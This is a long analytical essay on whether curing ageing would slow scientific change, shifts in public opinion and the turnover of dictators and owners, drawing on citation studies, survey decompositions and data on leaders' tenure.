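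Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing a paper in the top 5% for disruption fell with career age in every group. But the quarter with the highest β were about as disruptive late in their careers as the quarter with the lowest β were at the start. This finding uses the same contested index, and the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who stay open to new ideas may be more likely to change fields. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone inevitably becomes rigid after forty years. Generalists publish fewer papers than specialists and have become rarer over the past century. Careers now reward specialisation, even though specialists' work seems to suffer most with age.

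### What a cure for ageing would change

Scientists tend to change in at least three ways as they age. They decline physically, with slower thinking and less energy. They become more committed to the theories they have defended, the methods they have mastered and the reputation they have to protect. They also tend to gain control over posts, money and other people's careers as they become senior. Because these changes normally happen together, a simple comparison of old and young scientists cannot separate their effects.

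A cure for ageing would remove bodily decline if it worked on the brain. People would keep their commitments and have far longer to acquire more. Senior people would also stay in control for longer, because the cure would remove the illness and death that now end their control. So the more bodily decline explains the differences between old and young scientists, the less reason there is to fear ending ageing.

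Career data suggest that bodily ageing explains rather little of scientists' drift towards citing older literature. Cui and colleagues find that the drift proceeds at a roughly constant rate from the start of a career, when most scientists are in their twenties, whereas bodily deterioration mostly accelerates with age, as the doubling of the death rate every eight years shows. Early success speeds up the drift, and moving to another institution, taking up new topics or working with younger co-authors is associated with a slower one, though none of these changes how much the body has aged. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some mental abilities may decline slowly from early adulthood, and healthier or more energetic people may be the ones who move.

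Evans, one of the *Science* team, calls intellectual ageing "a social as well as a biological process". He compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Senior scientists also spend more of their time on administration and reviewing, which leaves less for reading. A 300-year-old scientist with a young brain would still face the same expectations and duties.

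Commitments can spread from senior scientists to junior ones. The *Science* team compared early drafts with the published versions and found that older reviewers push authors towards older references. They also found similar pressure within research groups. A field could therefore slow down by more than individual habits would explain. Cui and colleagues report that fields with a larger share of scientists who have published for twenty years or more take up new topics more slowly, and that a rise in this share usually comes before the slowdown. They do not claim to have established a cause. A promising new area would both attract young people and produce new topics, even if older scientists held no one back.

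If careers last forty years and the number of scientists is constant, about half of them have been publishing for more than twenty years. If nobody aged or retired and the yearly risk of death were 0.1%, about 98% would have been publishing that long. No field that Cui and colleagues studied comes close to that share, so their data can't show how quickly such a field would change.

Ending ageing could slow turnover more in scientific posts than in the population as a whole. A university with 1,000 permanent posts and 35-year careers fills about 29 vacancies a year. If its staff left only by dying, at a rate of 0.1% a year, it would fill one. Turnover would be 29 times slower, compared with 12.5 times for the whole population under the same assumptions, because most scientists today retire well before they die. Turnover therefore already depends more on retirement than on death, and people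 can keep retirement, or something like it, after ending ageing.

### When American professors no longer had to retire

In 1994 American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70. This is the closest thing to an experiment in letting senior scientists stay. The *Science* team compared the average age of references in American and British papers from 1989 to 1999, and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement caused American scientists to cite older literature.

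Larrègue and Gingras find this unconvincing, mostly for good reasons. The difference in the average age of references between the two countries is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries long before 1994, and Larrègue and Gingras found no break when they extended the series to 2024 using another database. From 1995 to 2024, the average reference was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. The *Science* team also had no direct data on scientists' ages, only on the time since their first publication. Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire but do not score higher for disruption than the United States. This last argument is weaker because it relies on the disruption index, which they reject.

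The best available experiment shows almost no effect, but the change it tested was very mild. A small minority of scientists could stay for some extra years past 70, and nearly all of them will have retired or died before long. Even if every one of them had blocked new ideas, the average age of references in a whole country's papers would hardly have changed. The age of references is also a weak proxy for whether good ideas received attention. The result is evidence against the view that giving the oldest scientists a few more years would visibly harm science, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if nobody had to leave for a thousand years.

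### Growing literature and longer training

Some of the apparent influence of older scientists may be unrelated to anyone's age. In many disciplines, the set of most-cited works has become older and more stable in recent decades. In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) define a discipline's elite papers as those that together receive 80% of its citations in a given year. The average age of these papers rose by almost five years over the study period, and the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less and less from one year to the next.

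They attribute this to the growth of the literature, more than 60% of which has appeared since 2000. Nobody can read that much, so scientists find papers partly by chance and partly through citations in other papers, which gives famous papers a lasting advantage. Houssard and colleagues built a simulation in which the number of papers grew exponentially and scientists found them only in these two ways. The canon aged in the simulation too, and it aged more as the literature grew, even though the simulated scientists did not become older or more stubborn.

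This probably accounts for some of the slower turnover of ideas in today's science, and it would continue whether or not people died of ageing. It can't account for all of the differences between scientists, because Cui and colleagues compare individuals with the average for all papers and still find that they diverge from that average as their careers advance. Ending ageing could also make the problem worse. If healthy scientists kept publishing for centuries while new ones joined them, the literature would grow faster, and newcomers would find it harder to get noticed even if every older colleague welcomed them.

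The growth of knowledge is also the best scientific argument for longer lives. Each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones whose population model was discussed earlier) calls this the burden of knowledge. Gingras and colleagues report that the average age at which American researchers with PhDs received their first NIH grant rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. For someone who retires at 65, that cuts the time left as an independent researcher from about 31 years to 23. If the average kept rising at that pace, it would reach 65 about a century after 2004.

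Trends like this rarely continue for that long, and longer training is only one possible cause. Another is that older scientists hold the money and the posts, and if so, the same figures support the case against longer lives. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. But if learning takes up more and more of each career, death at 80 is a growing problem for science, and the deaths of experienced people destroy knowledge that their successors must spend decades acquiring again. A person with several centuries of healthy life could master three or four fields and connect them. The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that someone who kept changing fields might also remain more open to new ideas than a specialist, though their data cover only careers of normal length.

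### Making room without funerals

If the main danger is that senior scientists stay in control, universities and funders could limit how long anyone runs a laboratory, edits a journal or sits on a grant panel. A scientist who had led a laboratory for thirty years could continue research under someone else or in another field. The *Science* team recommends milder measures, such as independent funding for young researchers, less hierarchical teams and easier movement between institutions. These would be useful even if nobody ever cures ageing.

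Rotation would limit the power scientists hold through formal posts more than the influence they have through reputation. Only six of the 452 stars in the study by Azoulay and colleagues held a position that a rule on grant panels or journal editors could take away, yet outsiders still stayed out of the stars' fields. The rule would also have to cover their collaborators, and even then an eminent scientist with no formal post might still discourage challengers.

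Requiring star scientists to change fields every few decades seems more promising. They would leave their old field open, as a death does, and enter the new one as beginners with no followers. They would probably resist, because they would lose much of their standing, and some fields would lose their best researcher too early. It's also uncertain whether outsiders would treat a star who had moved to a neighbouring field as gone. But science would keep the star's knowledge and future work, which it now loses when a star dies.

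## Whether moral and political views change by replacement or by persuasion

Experiments can settle many scientific disputes, so a good theory can win while its opponents are still alive. They can't settle whether abortion should be legal, which leaves more room for generational replacement to matter in morals and politics. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the view had become so rare that the country's main opinion survey dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Some of those adults had changed their minds and others had died. The second premise of the stagnation argument holds for values only if the deaths accounted for much of the decline.

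### Splitting a change of opinion in two

Suppose that 32% of adults support some reform, and that 58% support it 30 years later. In the meantime 40 of every 100 adults have died, and 40 young adults have taken their place. The rise in support is then

*r*(*n* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(*q*₂ − *q*₁)

where *r* is the share of adults replaced, *n* is support among the newcomers, *d* is support among those who died, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are support at the start and end among those who lived through the whole period. If *d* is 20%, *n* is 70%, and the survivors moved from 40% to 50%, replacement contributes 0.4 × 50 = 20 points and persuasion contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6. Replacement accounts for about three-quarters of the change.

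Researchers do the same sum over many birth years. "Persuasion" is a loose name for the second term, which covers every reason living people change their answers, including new circumstances. The two terms can have opposite signs. The sociologist James Davis, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, divided the trends in 42 American survey questions this way. He called differences between generations the climate and movements within generations the weather, and he thought America under Ronald Reagan had conservative weather in a climate that was still becoming more liberal.

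The same invented numbers show what could happen without ageing:

| Over the 30 years | Support at the end (32% at the start) |
| --- | --- |
| 40 of every 100 adults die and 40 newcomers arrive | 58% |
| Nobody dies and 40 newcomers arrive | 47% |
| 3 die, at any age, and 3 newcomers arrive | 39% |
| Nobody dies or arrives | 38% |

The third row roughly corresponds to a yearly death rate of 0.1% in a constant population. Newcomers shift opinion considerably even if nobody dies, so the birth rate matters as much here as it did for the share of young people. All four rows assume that survivors would change their minds by the same amount, though they might change less if there were fewer young people to argue with.

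### What the surveys show

*Societies change their minds faster than people do*, an article in The Economist, found that replacement outweighed persuasion on six of eight political questions. The exceptions were gay marriage and the legalisation of marijuana. Averaged over the questions, replacement had about twice the effect of changes within generations. The article draws on the General Social Survey, which the University of Chicago has conducted among Americans every year or two since 1972. People have cited the finding in online debates about ending ageing.

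Attitudes to communist books are an extreme case of change by replacement. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban these books from public libraries. Support for a ban was 55% among those born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 overall support had fallen to about a quarter, although views within each generation had hardly moved. Over the same period, people born before 1928 fell from 49% of respondents to none, while millennials, who strongly oppose a ban, rose from none to 36%.

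On gay marriage, by contrast, many people changed their minds. Between 2004 and the late 2010s, support rose from 45% to 78% among people born after 1980, and from 20% to 49% among those born between 1928 and 1945. The youngest people in the older group were almost 60 in 2004.

If replacement generally contributed twice as much as persuasion, the average ratio, persuasion would account for a third of all change in opinion. If turnover were 12.5 times slower, as in the constant population with a 0.1% death rate, and persuasion were unaffected, opinion would change at about 39% of its present speed (1/3 + 2/3 ÷ 12.5). A shift that now takes 50 years would take about 130. This is a crude estimate from eight questions in one country, and the ratio varied very widely between them. If replacement accounted for all the change, as with communist books, the same shift would take more than 600 years,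 while the shift on gay marriage would have slowed much less.

Broader analyses of the same data also leave a substantial role for persuasion. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* found that recent generations were more liberal than the oldest ones on 62% of the variables analysed and more conservative on 5%. Within generations, opinion became more liberal over time on 51% of the variables and more conservative on 11%. Change within generations is therefore common, though usually smaller than the differences between them.

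Replacement explains little of the change in American opinion on abortion. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports minimal differences between generations and larger ones between survey years. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and sharply more conservative around the early 2000s. It has since gradually moved back, and was at its most liberal in 2022. When newcomers hold much the same views as the people they replace, *n* − *d* is close to zero, and ending ageing would hardly affect the outcome.

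The best-known case for replacement outside the United States concerns postmaterialism, which means giving priority to self-expression and quality of life over economic and physical security. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, argues that people tend to adopt values that fit what they experienced first-hand in their formative years. So if a country becomes safer and richer, its young people hold different values from its old people, and society changes gradually as the young replace the old. Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, tested this with surveys from the early 1970s to 1990. Replacement was the main force behind the trend in these values in France, Italy and Ireland, and it contributed to the growth of postmaterialism in Germany, Britain, the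 Netherlands and Denmark.

Inglehart's account probably gives too little weight to adult learning. Over a longer run of European data, each generation became more postmaterialist as prosperity grew, and this was a lasting trend, not just short-lived reactions to good and bad years. But if generations differ because they grew up in different conditions, as his theory holds, a society whose conditions changed slowly would produce newcomers who resembled their elders. Ending ageing could then slow the replacement of one generation by another and also narrow the gap between them, which a simple decomposition misses.

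How easily people can talk about a subject also seems to matter. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) finds that replacement explains more of the change on sensitive issues, again with gay rights as an exception. This is worrying for a society without ageing, because some of its worst moral mistakes could concern subjects people find awkward to raise.

### Whether adults make lasting changes

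Repeated surveys of different people can't show who changed. Panel studies question the same people several times, but they raise another problem, because people often give a different answer one year and return to the old one later. Kiley and Vaisey used three rounds of interviews over four years to separate these cases. They predicted each person's third answer from a weighted average of the first two,

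φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer

and estimated φ. If people only wobble around a fixed view, both earlier answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds for good, the second answer is the better guide and φ moves towards 1.

They applied this to 183 questions put to Americans between 2006 and 2014. When asked whether a woman who has been raped should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 of these people should have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. This was one of the more changeable questions. There was no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and it affected no more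 than 5% of people on any of them.

For most questions, fewer than 1% of adults made a lasting change of view over two years. Even at 1%, with different people changing each time, it would take 100 years for half of a group to make one lasting change on a given question. In a population where everyone dies at 80, half of all adults die and are replaced in about 30 years.

This method misses an important kind of change. If nearly everybody becomes slightly more favourable to something, the shift goes into a constant in the equation and does not raise φ, yet such a shift can change a country's opinion without anyone dying. This may explain why Kiley and Vaisey credit recent change in views on marijuana mainly to replacement, while The Economist found that people had changed their minds. The periods also differ, but a decomposition counts general shifts and is probably the better guide here.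 The panel evidence is stronger in showing that few individuals move away from the position they held relative to others.

Four years is also a short time in which to see people change their minds. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six longer panel surveys, some lasting decades, and modelled each person's views as a separate straight line. This model of gradual, lasting change fitted best for 297 of 428 measures, while a model of settled views fitted best for 112. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade (a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person's answer and the average answer). At that rate, a person who kept moving in one direction would shift by 0.7 standard deviations in a century, which is a large change. Someone whose direction varied at random from decade to decade would typically end up only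 about 0.2 standard deviations from where they started.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, think that these two results hardly conflict, and that researchers had spent too long asking whether adults change instead of how much. They compared the lasting change in people's answers with the initial differences between people. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change accounted for less than 10% of the combined variation on average. That share was close to zero for civil liberties, abortion, trust in other people and civic duty, and much higher for life satisfaction and views on government benefits. In a later version of the paper, with 610 questions, they describe the field as having converged on the conclusion that rates of lasting change are low.

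Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, followed people through up to 17 rounds of questions and concluded that replacement drives most cultural change but not all of it, and that the pattern may not hold for issues that are prominent enough.

The premise is fairly well supported for values, and better supported than it was for science. For most moral and political questions in rich democracies, replacement probably accounts for more change than persuasion. Other processes also contribute, and nobody has observed how people would behave if they knew their opponents weren't going to die.

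### How much of the rigidity a treatment could remove

In *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, Andy McKenzie expects future medicine to treat the loss of neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself) that occurs in some older people. One commenter on the post was willing to bet that biology is a big reason old people change their minds less, citing accumulated damage and mental fatigue as well as reduced plasticity.

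Bodily ageing seems to be a minor reason that moral and political views stop changing, because many settle before most people have suffered much damage from ageing. Kiley and Vaisey found that most views on gender, race and family had settled by 18, the age at which people enter the survey. Lasting change in whether people call themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after 30. Of the 108 questions with any sign of lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference in how much younger and older adults changed, and older adults changed more on eight of those. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to consider until middle age.

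Old people can also change their views a great deal when an issue is prominent enough. Support for gay marriage rose by 29 points among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, compared with 33 points among those born after 1980. If ageing brains were the main obstacle to changing one's mind, the gap should have been much larger.

The evidence on education points in the same direction. On more than 80% of questions in the American panels, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among graduates than among non-graduates. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may make people's views more fixed, though they warn that age, class and other differences could explain the pattern. If college does have this effect, a drug for ageing would not undo it.

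Not all of the evidence fits. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* cites several studies in which people within each generation became more conservative as they aged. Kiley and Vaisey would have missed this if most people's views shifted together. But the cause could be owning property, having children or gaining seniority rather than bodily ageing, in which case a longer life would give these influences more time to act.

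People's views may also settle partly because young brains mature, and Bradshaw pointed out that no therapy for ageing would undo that normal development. Medicine might one day make adult minds more plastic than is natural, but it is unclear whether many people would want their convictions to become easier to change.

If ageing doesn't fix people's views, a healthy 300-year-old need not be more rigid than a 40-year-old. Edelmann and colleagues can't tell whether adults change little because they have become less able or willing to, or because situations that prompt lasting change are rare in adult life. If the rarity of such situations is the reason, a life with several careers, migrations and families would contain more of them than a life of 80 years. McKenzie makes the related point that societies could rearrange the usual sequence of education followed by work.

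Another commenter applied an idea from computer science, that a program choosing repeatedly between known and unknown options should explore more when it has more choices left. By this reasoning, old people stop looking for new ideas partly because they have little time left to use them, and people with centuries ahead would stay curious. At a constant death rate, a person's expected remaining years never fall, so this motive for exploring would never weaken. But a good learner also explores less as it becomes more confident, however long it has left. People already settle their politics by 30, with half a century to go, so having little time left can't be the main cause. Most people also gain little personally from improving their moral views, whereas they do gain from finding a better restaurant.

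### The case for newcomers

Three philosophical critics of very long lives value generational renewal for different reasons. In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas borrowed Hannah Arendt's term "natality", the capacity of each newborn person to begin something new. He argued that newcomers see the world for the first time, wonder at things that habit has made invisible to others, and start from where their predecessors finished. Because the Earth has limited room, Jonas thought that a society that abolished death would also have to abolish births, and would become a world of old people without surprises. He also doubted that a finite brain could hold an endless life. He expected that a person who lived forever would either lose their past, and their identity with it, or live so much in the past that they had no real present.

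Jonas's social argument is about births. A society that ended ageing but kept having as many children as before would have just as many people seeing the world for the first time, at least until it ran out of room. Surveys can't measure the wonder he had in mind, but they support the weaker claim that people are most open to new views when young.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, argues in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001) that wanting to prolong one's own life indefinitely conflicts with a wholehearted commitment to having and raising children. Parents pass on their hopes and traditions, but they must eventually make way for their children to flourish. This is more a moral ideal about what parents owe their children than a prediction, so polling data can't refute it. But Kass assumes that children can't flourish while their parents are alive,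 which is doubtful when most people already reach middle age with at least one living parent. Parents may be able to make way for their children just by giving up authority.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes the most testable argument of the three. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he writes that events such as a depression or a war shape each generation's outlook, and that much political change happens only when one generation succeeds another. With several generations active at once, the young would always be a small minority and no generational change would be decisive. The survey evidence mostly supports this mechanism. The second row of the invented example illustrates its effect, with newcomers who used to raise support to 58% now raising it only to 47%, short of a majority. As a remedy, Fukuyama writes that societies would have to require people to retrain repeatedly and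 accept a lower position later in life.

In *The ethics of human life extension*, the bioethicist Chris Gyngell (2015) argues on evolutionary grounds that radical increases in life expectancy could make humanity less able to adapt, both biologically and culturally. He thinks this could leave the species more vulnerable to extinction, damage valuable institutions and practices, and slow moral progress. The biological route seems much weaker than the cultural one, because genetic adaptation takes many generations, and people facing a new disease or climate would rely on medicine and technology long before natural selection helped them.

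A later article that Gyngell co-wrote for The Conversation focuses on culture. Overpopulation would force birth rates down, generational turnover would slow, and people who had formed their moral views more than a century earlier would remain in power. Even with sharp minds, they would suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. Past societies endorsed slavery and criminalised homosexuality, so ours is probably making grave mistakes too, and slower turnover could mean people take longer to notice them.

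This is the strongest moral argument for renewal, because it doesn't require anyone to know today which views are wrong. But one of its two examples, attitudes to homosexuality, fits it poorly, because it is the best-documented case of people changing their minds within their own lifetimes.

### Drift, memory and a stake in the future

Matthew Barnett, who expects longer lives to slow the drift of values, replies that generational change may be drift rather than progress. Every generation judges its ancestors by its own standards, so the changes that led to its present views will look like progress whatever those views are. If values only drift, slowing them down does no harm, and anyone who thinks their present values are good should welcome it.

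American opinion has moved in a fairly steady direction since 1972, with new generations more liberal on 62% of the variables and more conservative on 5%. That doesn't prove moral improvement. On Inglehart's theory, the shift comes from rising security, so a few poor and dangerous decades could reverse it without anyone discovering a new moral argument. How a view spreads may be a better clue. Support for gay marriage grew among people who had been brought up to reject it, a test that views spreading only by replacement have not passed. If passing that test is a sign of progress, the changes that would slow most in a world without ageing have, on average, a weaker claim to be progress. The clue is unreliable, though, because people who profit from an injustice are hard to persuade however good the arguments are. Waiting for them to agree could take a very long time.

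Barnett's reply therefore reduces the expected moral harm from slower replacement but doesn't remove it. A society that is wrong about something important needs some way to change its views, even if the same process would sometimes lead it to abandon a correct one.

Experience can also help people protect what is worth keeping. People who lived under a dictatorship, or saw children die of diseases that vaccines now prevent, know first-hand what certain institutions are for. When they die, the electorate loses that knowledge, and later generations can learn it only from books and films. But without death from ageing, grudges would last longer too. A population that included veterans of every war of the past 500 years might be unusually committed to defending peace, or might never forgive its neighbours.

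Another reply is that people who expect to be alive in 2500 have a personal stake in the future, because they would have to live with the debts, climate and political system they helped create. This is a good reason to expect more patience over shared long-term problems. It is a weaker reason to expect people to correct moral errors that harm others, such as foreigners or animals, because those who benefit from the errors could go on benefiting for centuries.

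McKenzie goes further and suggests that, after adjusting for lost neuroplasticity and for how societies now organise education and careers, one might call death and cultural evolution "orthogonal", meaning that neither depends on the other. He also doubts that people from the past would feel hopelessly out of place today if they had plenty of time to get used to new norms. The panel studies count against both claims as predictions, because most adults change their moral and political views little over the decades researchers have followed them, and there is no sign that loss of neuroplasticity is the main reason.

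McKenzie is still right on the narrower point that wanting to live, or wanting other people not to die against their will, doesn't commit anyone to keeping their opinions or resisting those of the young. But these desires don't make persuasion any faster. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the speed of change on gay rights to heavy public attention and an active social movement, and they note that only a few issues can attract that much attention at once. A population that depended on persuasion would have to address its moral questions a few at a time, and those that few people cared to raise could go unaddressed for centuries.

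## Whether rulers and owners would keep power for longer

Public opinion can change while the same people stay in charge, because a ruler can jail those who disagree and an owner can refuse to sell. How quickly power changes hands therefore depends mostly on how people lose it. At present, anyone who doesn't lose power some other way eventually loses it by dying. Ending ageing would matter most for rulers and owners who would otherwise have kept power until they died of old age.

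### How much longer dictators would stay

Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at the University of Oxford, tried to estimate the effect on dictators and described his result in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He took databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which describes a leader's hazard of losing office as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

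where *t* is time in office, *h*₀ is a baseline hazard that all leaders share, and each *x* is a characteristic such as age or how authoritarian the country is. Each β measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. If β for age were 0.03, for example, every extra year of age would raise the risk by about 3%. Holding the age term fixed while time in office runs on gives a picture of a ruler who doesn't age.

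Sandberg estimated that authoritarian rulers who did not age would stay in power about four years longer on average, around a third more than the current 12 years or so. He says the effect is modest because most dictators lose power to people in their own circle before ageing ends their rule. New rulers have many enemies and often lose power quickly. The risk drops as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Sandberg seems never to have published the full model, so other researchers can't check it, and the four-year figure is a rough estimate.

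The average also combines many rulers who held power briefly with a few who held it for a long time, and death ends a far larger share of the long reigns. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examined 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who held power at some point from 1992 to 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common way to leave, at 31%, ahead of revolts at 24% and coups at 10%. It accounted for 40% of exits among long-time "personalist" rulers, who keep power in their own hands instead of sharing it with a party, royal family or junta. Among personalist rulers who were also 65 or older, it accounted for half.

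That last group ruled for 36 years on average. If a cure for ageing prevented nearly all of their deaths and changed nothing else, their chance of losing power in any given year would halve and their remaining time in office would double. After their twentieth year in power, they would stay for about 32 more years instead of 16. That gain of 16 years is four times Sandberg's average.

Other risks would probably change, though it is hard to say in which direction. An ambitious deputy can now wait for an elderly ruler to die. If the ruler might live for centuries, waiting is pointless and a coup looks more attractive. But a ruler who stays vigorous is harder to overthrow, and supporters can expect their rewards to last longer.

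Longer lives may already have kept some dictators in office. According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders have stayed at around 55. He finds that medical advances and better strategies for holding on to power explain the rise better than dictators taking office later in life. He also links the rise to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Some of that harm could come from rulers' mental and physical decline, which a cure for ageing would prevent. The steady age of democratic leaders suggests that elections are already the main way they are removed.

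### The few who might stay for centuries

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote *Against immortality?*, found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring. He worried less about the average dictator than about the few who might stay in power for an extremely long time. He supposed, for example, that 2% of dictators could work out how to keep unbreakable control of their country for over 1,000 years, and doubted that historical data could reveal such a group.

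The table gives the chance of staying in power under different constant hazard rates.

| Yearly risk of losing power | Average time in office | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3% | 12 years | 1.6% | 0.02% | practically never |
| 6.25% | 16 years | 4.4% | 0.2% | practically never |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% | 37% |

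The first two rows correspond to Sandberg's averages with and without ageing. Adding four years to the average makes a century of rule about eight times as likely, though it remains rare. If 2% of dictators had the risk in the last row, 37% of that group would last 1,000 years, which is about one in 136 of all dictators.

These two estimates conflict. A group of that size would add about 20 years to the average time in office (2% of 1,000 years), five times Sandberg's estimate of four years. If his estimate were exactly right, at most 0.4% of dictators could have an average tenure of 1,000 years. But his data can't rule out a larger group, because every ruler in them aged. A Cox model's baseline hazard comes from observed careers, none of which lasted 200 years. Even if the model fits the first 40 years of rule well, it may not usefully predict the next 400.

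Even if few dictators ruled for very long, they could matter a great deal over time, since a country that keeps replacing one dictator with another will eventually get one who stays. Suppose that 2% of dictators average 1,000 years in power, the rest average 16, and another dictator always follows. In the long run, the long-ruling dictators would control about 56% of dictatorships at any given time (0.02 × 1,000 = 20, 0.98 × 16 ≈ 16, and 20/36 ≈ 56%). A particular country would take roughly 800 years, on average, to get its first long-ruling dictator.

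The 2% is only an illustration, and a yearly risk as low as 0.1% would be hard to achieve. The 0.07% yearly risk of death that would remain without ageing accounts for most of that, so the ruler would have to be almost completely safe from coups, revolts, wars and assassins. Very loyal AI guards or backup copies of the ruler might make that possible, but no dictator today is nearly that safe. If the yearly risk were 1%, almost no rulers would last 1,000 years, though more than a third would last a century.

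A commenter argued to Cotton-Barratt that ending ageing would also save brilliant people, who cooperate better than dictators and would eventually far outnumber them. Cotton-Barratt replied that dictators would use violence against the people who most threatened them. The commenter's argument is stronger when the brilliant people live in other countries, where a dictator can't easily reach them.

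### What changes when a dictator dies

If dictatorships carried on much as before after each death, keeping the ruler alive would make little difference. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, conclude that death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, rarely creates an opening for a new regime. By a regime they mean the group in power and its rules for governing. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), which the two researchers wrote, gives the main figures for all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012:

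| | After a natural death | After other exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| New regime is a democracy, where the regime fell | 30% | 46% |

By these figures, only about 4% of natural deaths led to democracy within a year (30% of the 13% in which the regime fell), compared with 26% of other exits. Highly personalised dictatorships were more fragile than those with strong institutions, but only 22% of the personalised ones collapsed when the ruler died.

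In another account, the same researchers write that the regime persisted in 92% of cases. They again cover 79 dictators, but they give the period as 1946 to 2014 and say only that the regime persisted "after the autocrat's death", without specifying a full further year. The higher figure, a difference of about four regimes, probably reflects this looser test of survival.

Comparing rulers' deaths with other exits from office makes death look more stabilising than it is. Those other exits include revolts and coups, which are often how a regime falls, so fewer regimes survive them. Rulers who die in office have also held power for 16 years on average, against seven for those who leave in other ways, and the elites around them have mostly chosen not to challenge them. Those elites have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges. Judging the effect of ending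 ageing would require knowing what would have happened if the same rulers had lived.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, come closer to answering that. (This is the Benjamin Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge.) They studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War. Such deaths happen at more or less random times, so an unusual change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, and calculated

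*J* = average of (change in growth)² / (2σ²/5)

where σ² is the normal year-to-year variance of growth in that country. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. This implies that an autocrat who is one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats without parties or a legislature to restrain them. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth.

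However, the average change in growth when leaders died was almost exactly zero, and neither the leader's age nor their time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. This counts against the idea that dictators' economic policies get steadily worse the longer they rule, at least over the decades in the data. It also fits poorly with Nyrup's finding that growth tends to be lower under older dictators.

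On this evidence, when an autocrat dies, the next ruler is effectively chosen at random. Ending ageing would make these changes of ruler rarer, which would not lower growth on average but would make the effects of a bad ruler last much longer. A ruler one standard deviation below average who stayed for 50 years would leave the country with little more than a third of the income it would otherwise have had. Good rulers could stay for longer too, but they are more likely to respect term limits and accept election defeats, so the rulers who stayed would probably be worse than average.

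It would also be hard to decide which rulers were worth keeping. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Jones and Olken found that leaders can matter as a group, but nobody can reliably tell whether a particular leader was good or just lucky.

Killing an autocrat seems to open up politics more than a natural death does. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) summarises later work in which Jones and Olken compared assassinations with failed attempts. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if the autocrat died. This suggests one person's presence can hold back change, even in a regime with many other supporters. Assassins could still kill a ruler who didn't age, so this route to change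 would remain.

Counting surviving regimes also misses change within them. The Communist Party stayed in power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, so China counts as continuity. Yet Deng Xiaoping soon turned the country towards markets, and Jones and Olken report that growth rose from an average of 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards. More generally, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in a 2022 article that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who concentrated power and ruled for 20 years or more. So a long-time ruler's death often improves people's lives even when it doesn't bring democracy.

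### Life extension and lasting totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument that longer lives could make tyranny last, and Mao's death is central to it. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks why the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived and whether future ones would be too. Such regimes try to remake how people think and behave, which takes far more brutality than staying in power. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

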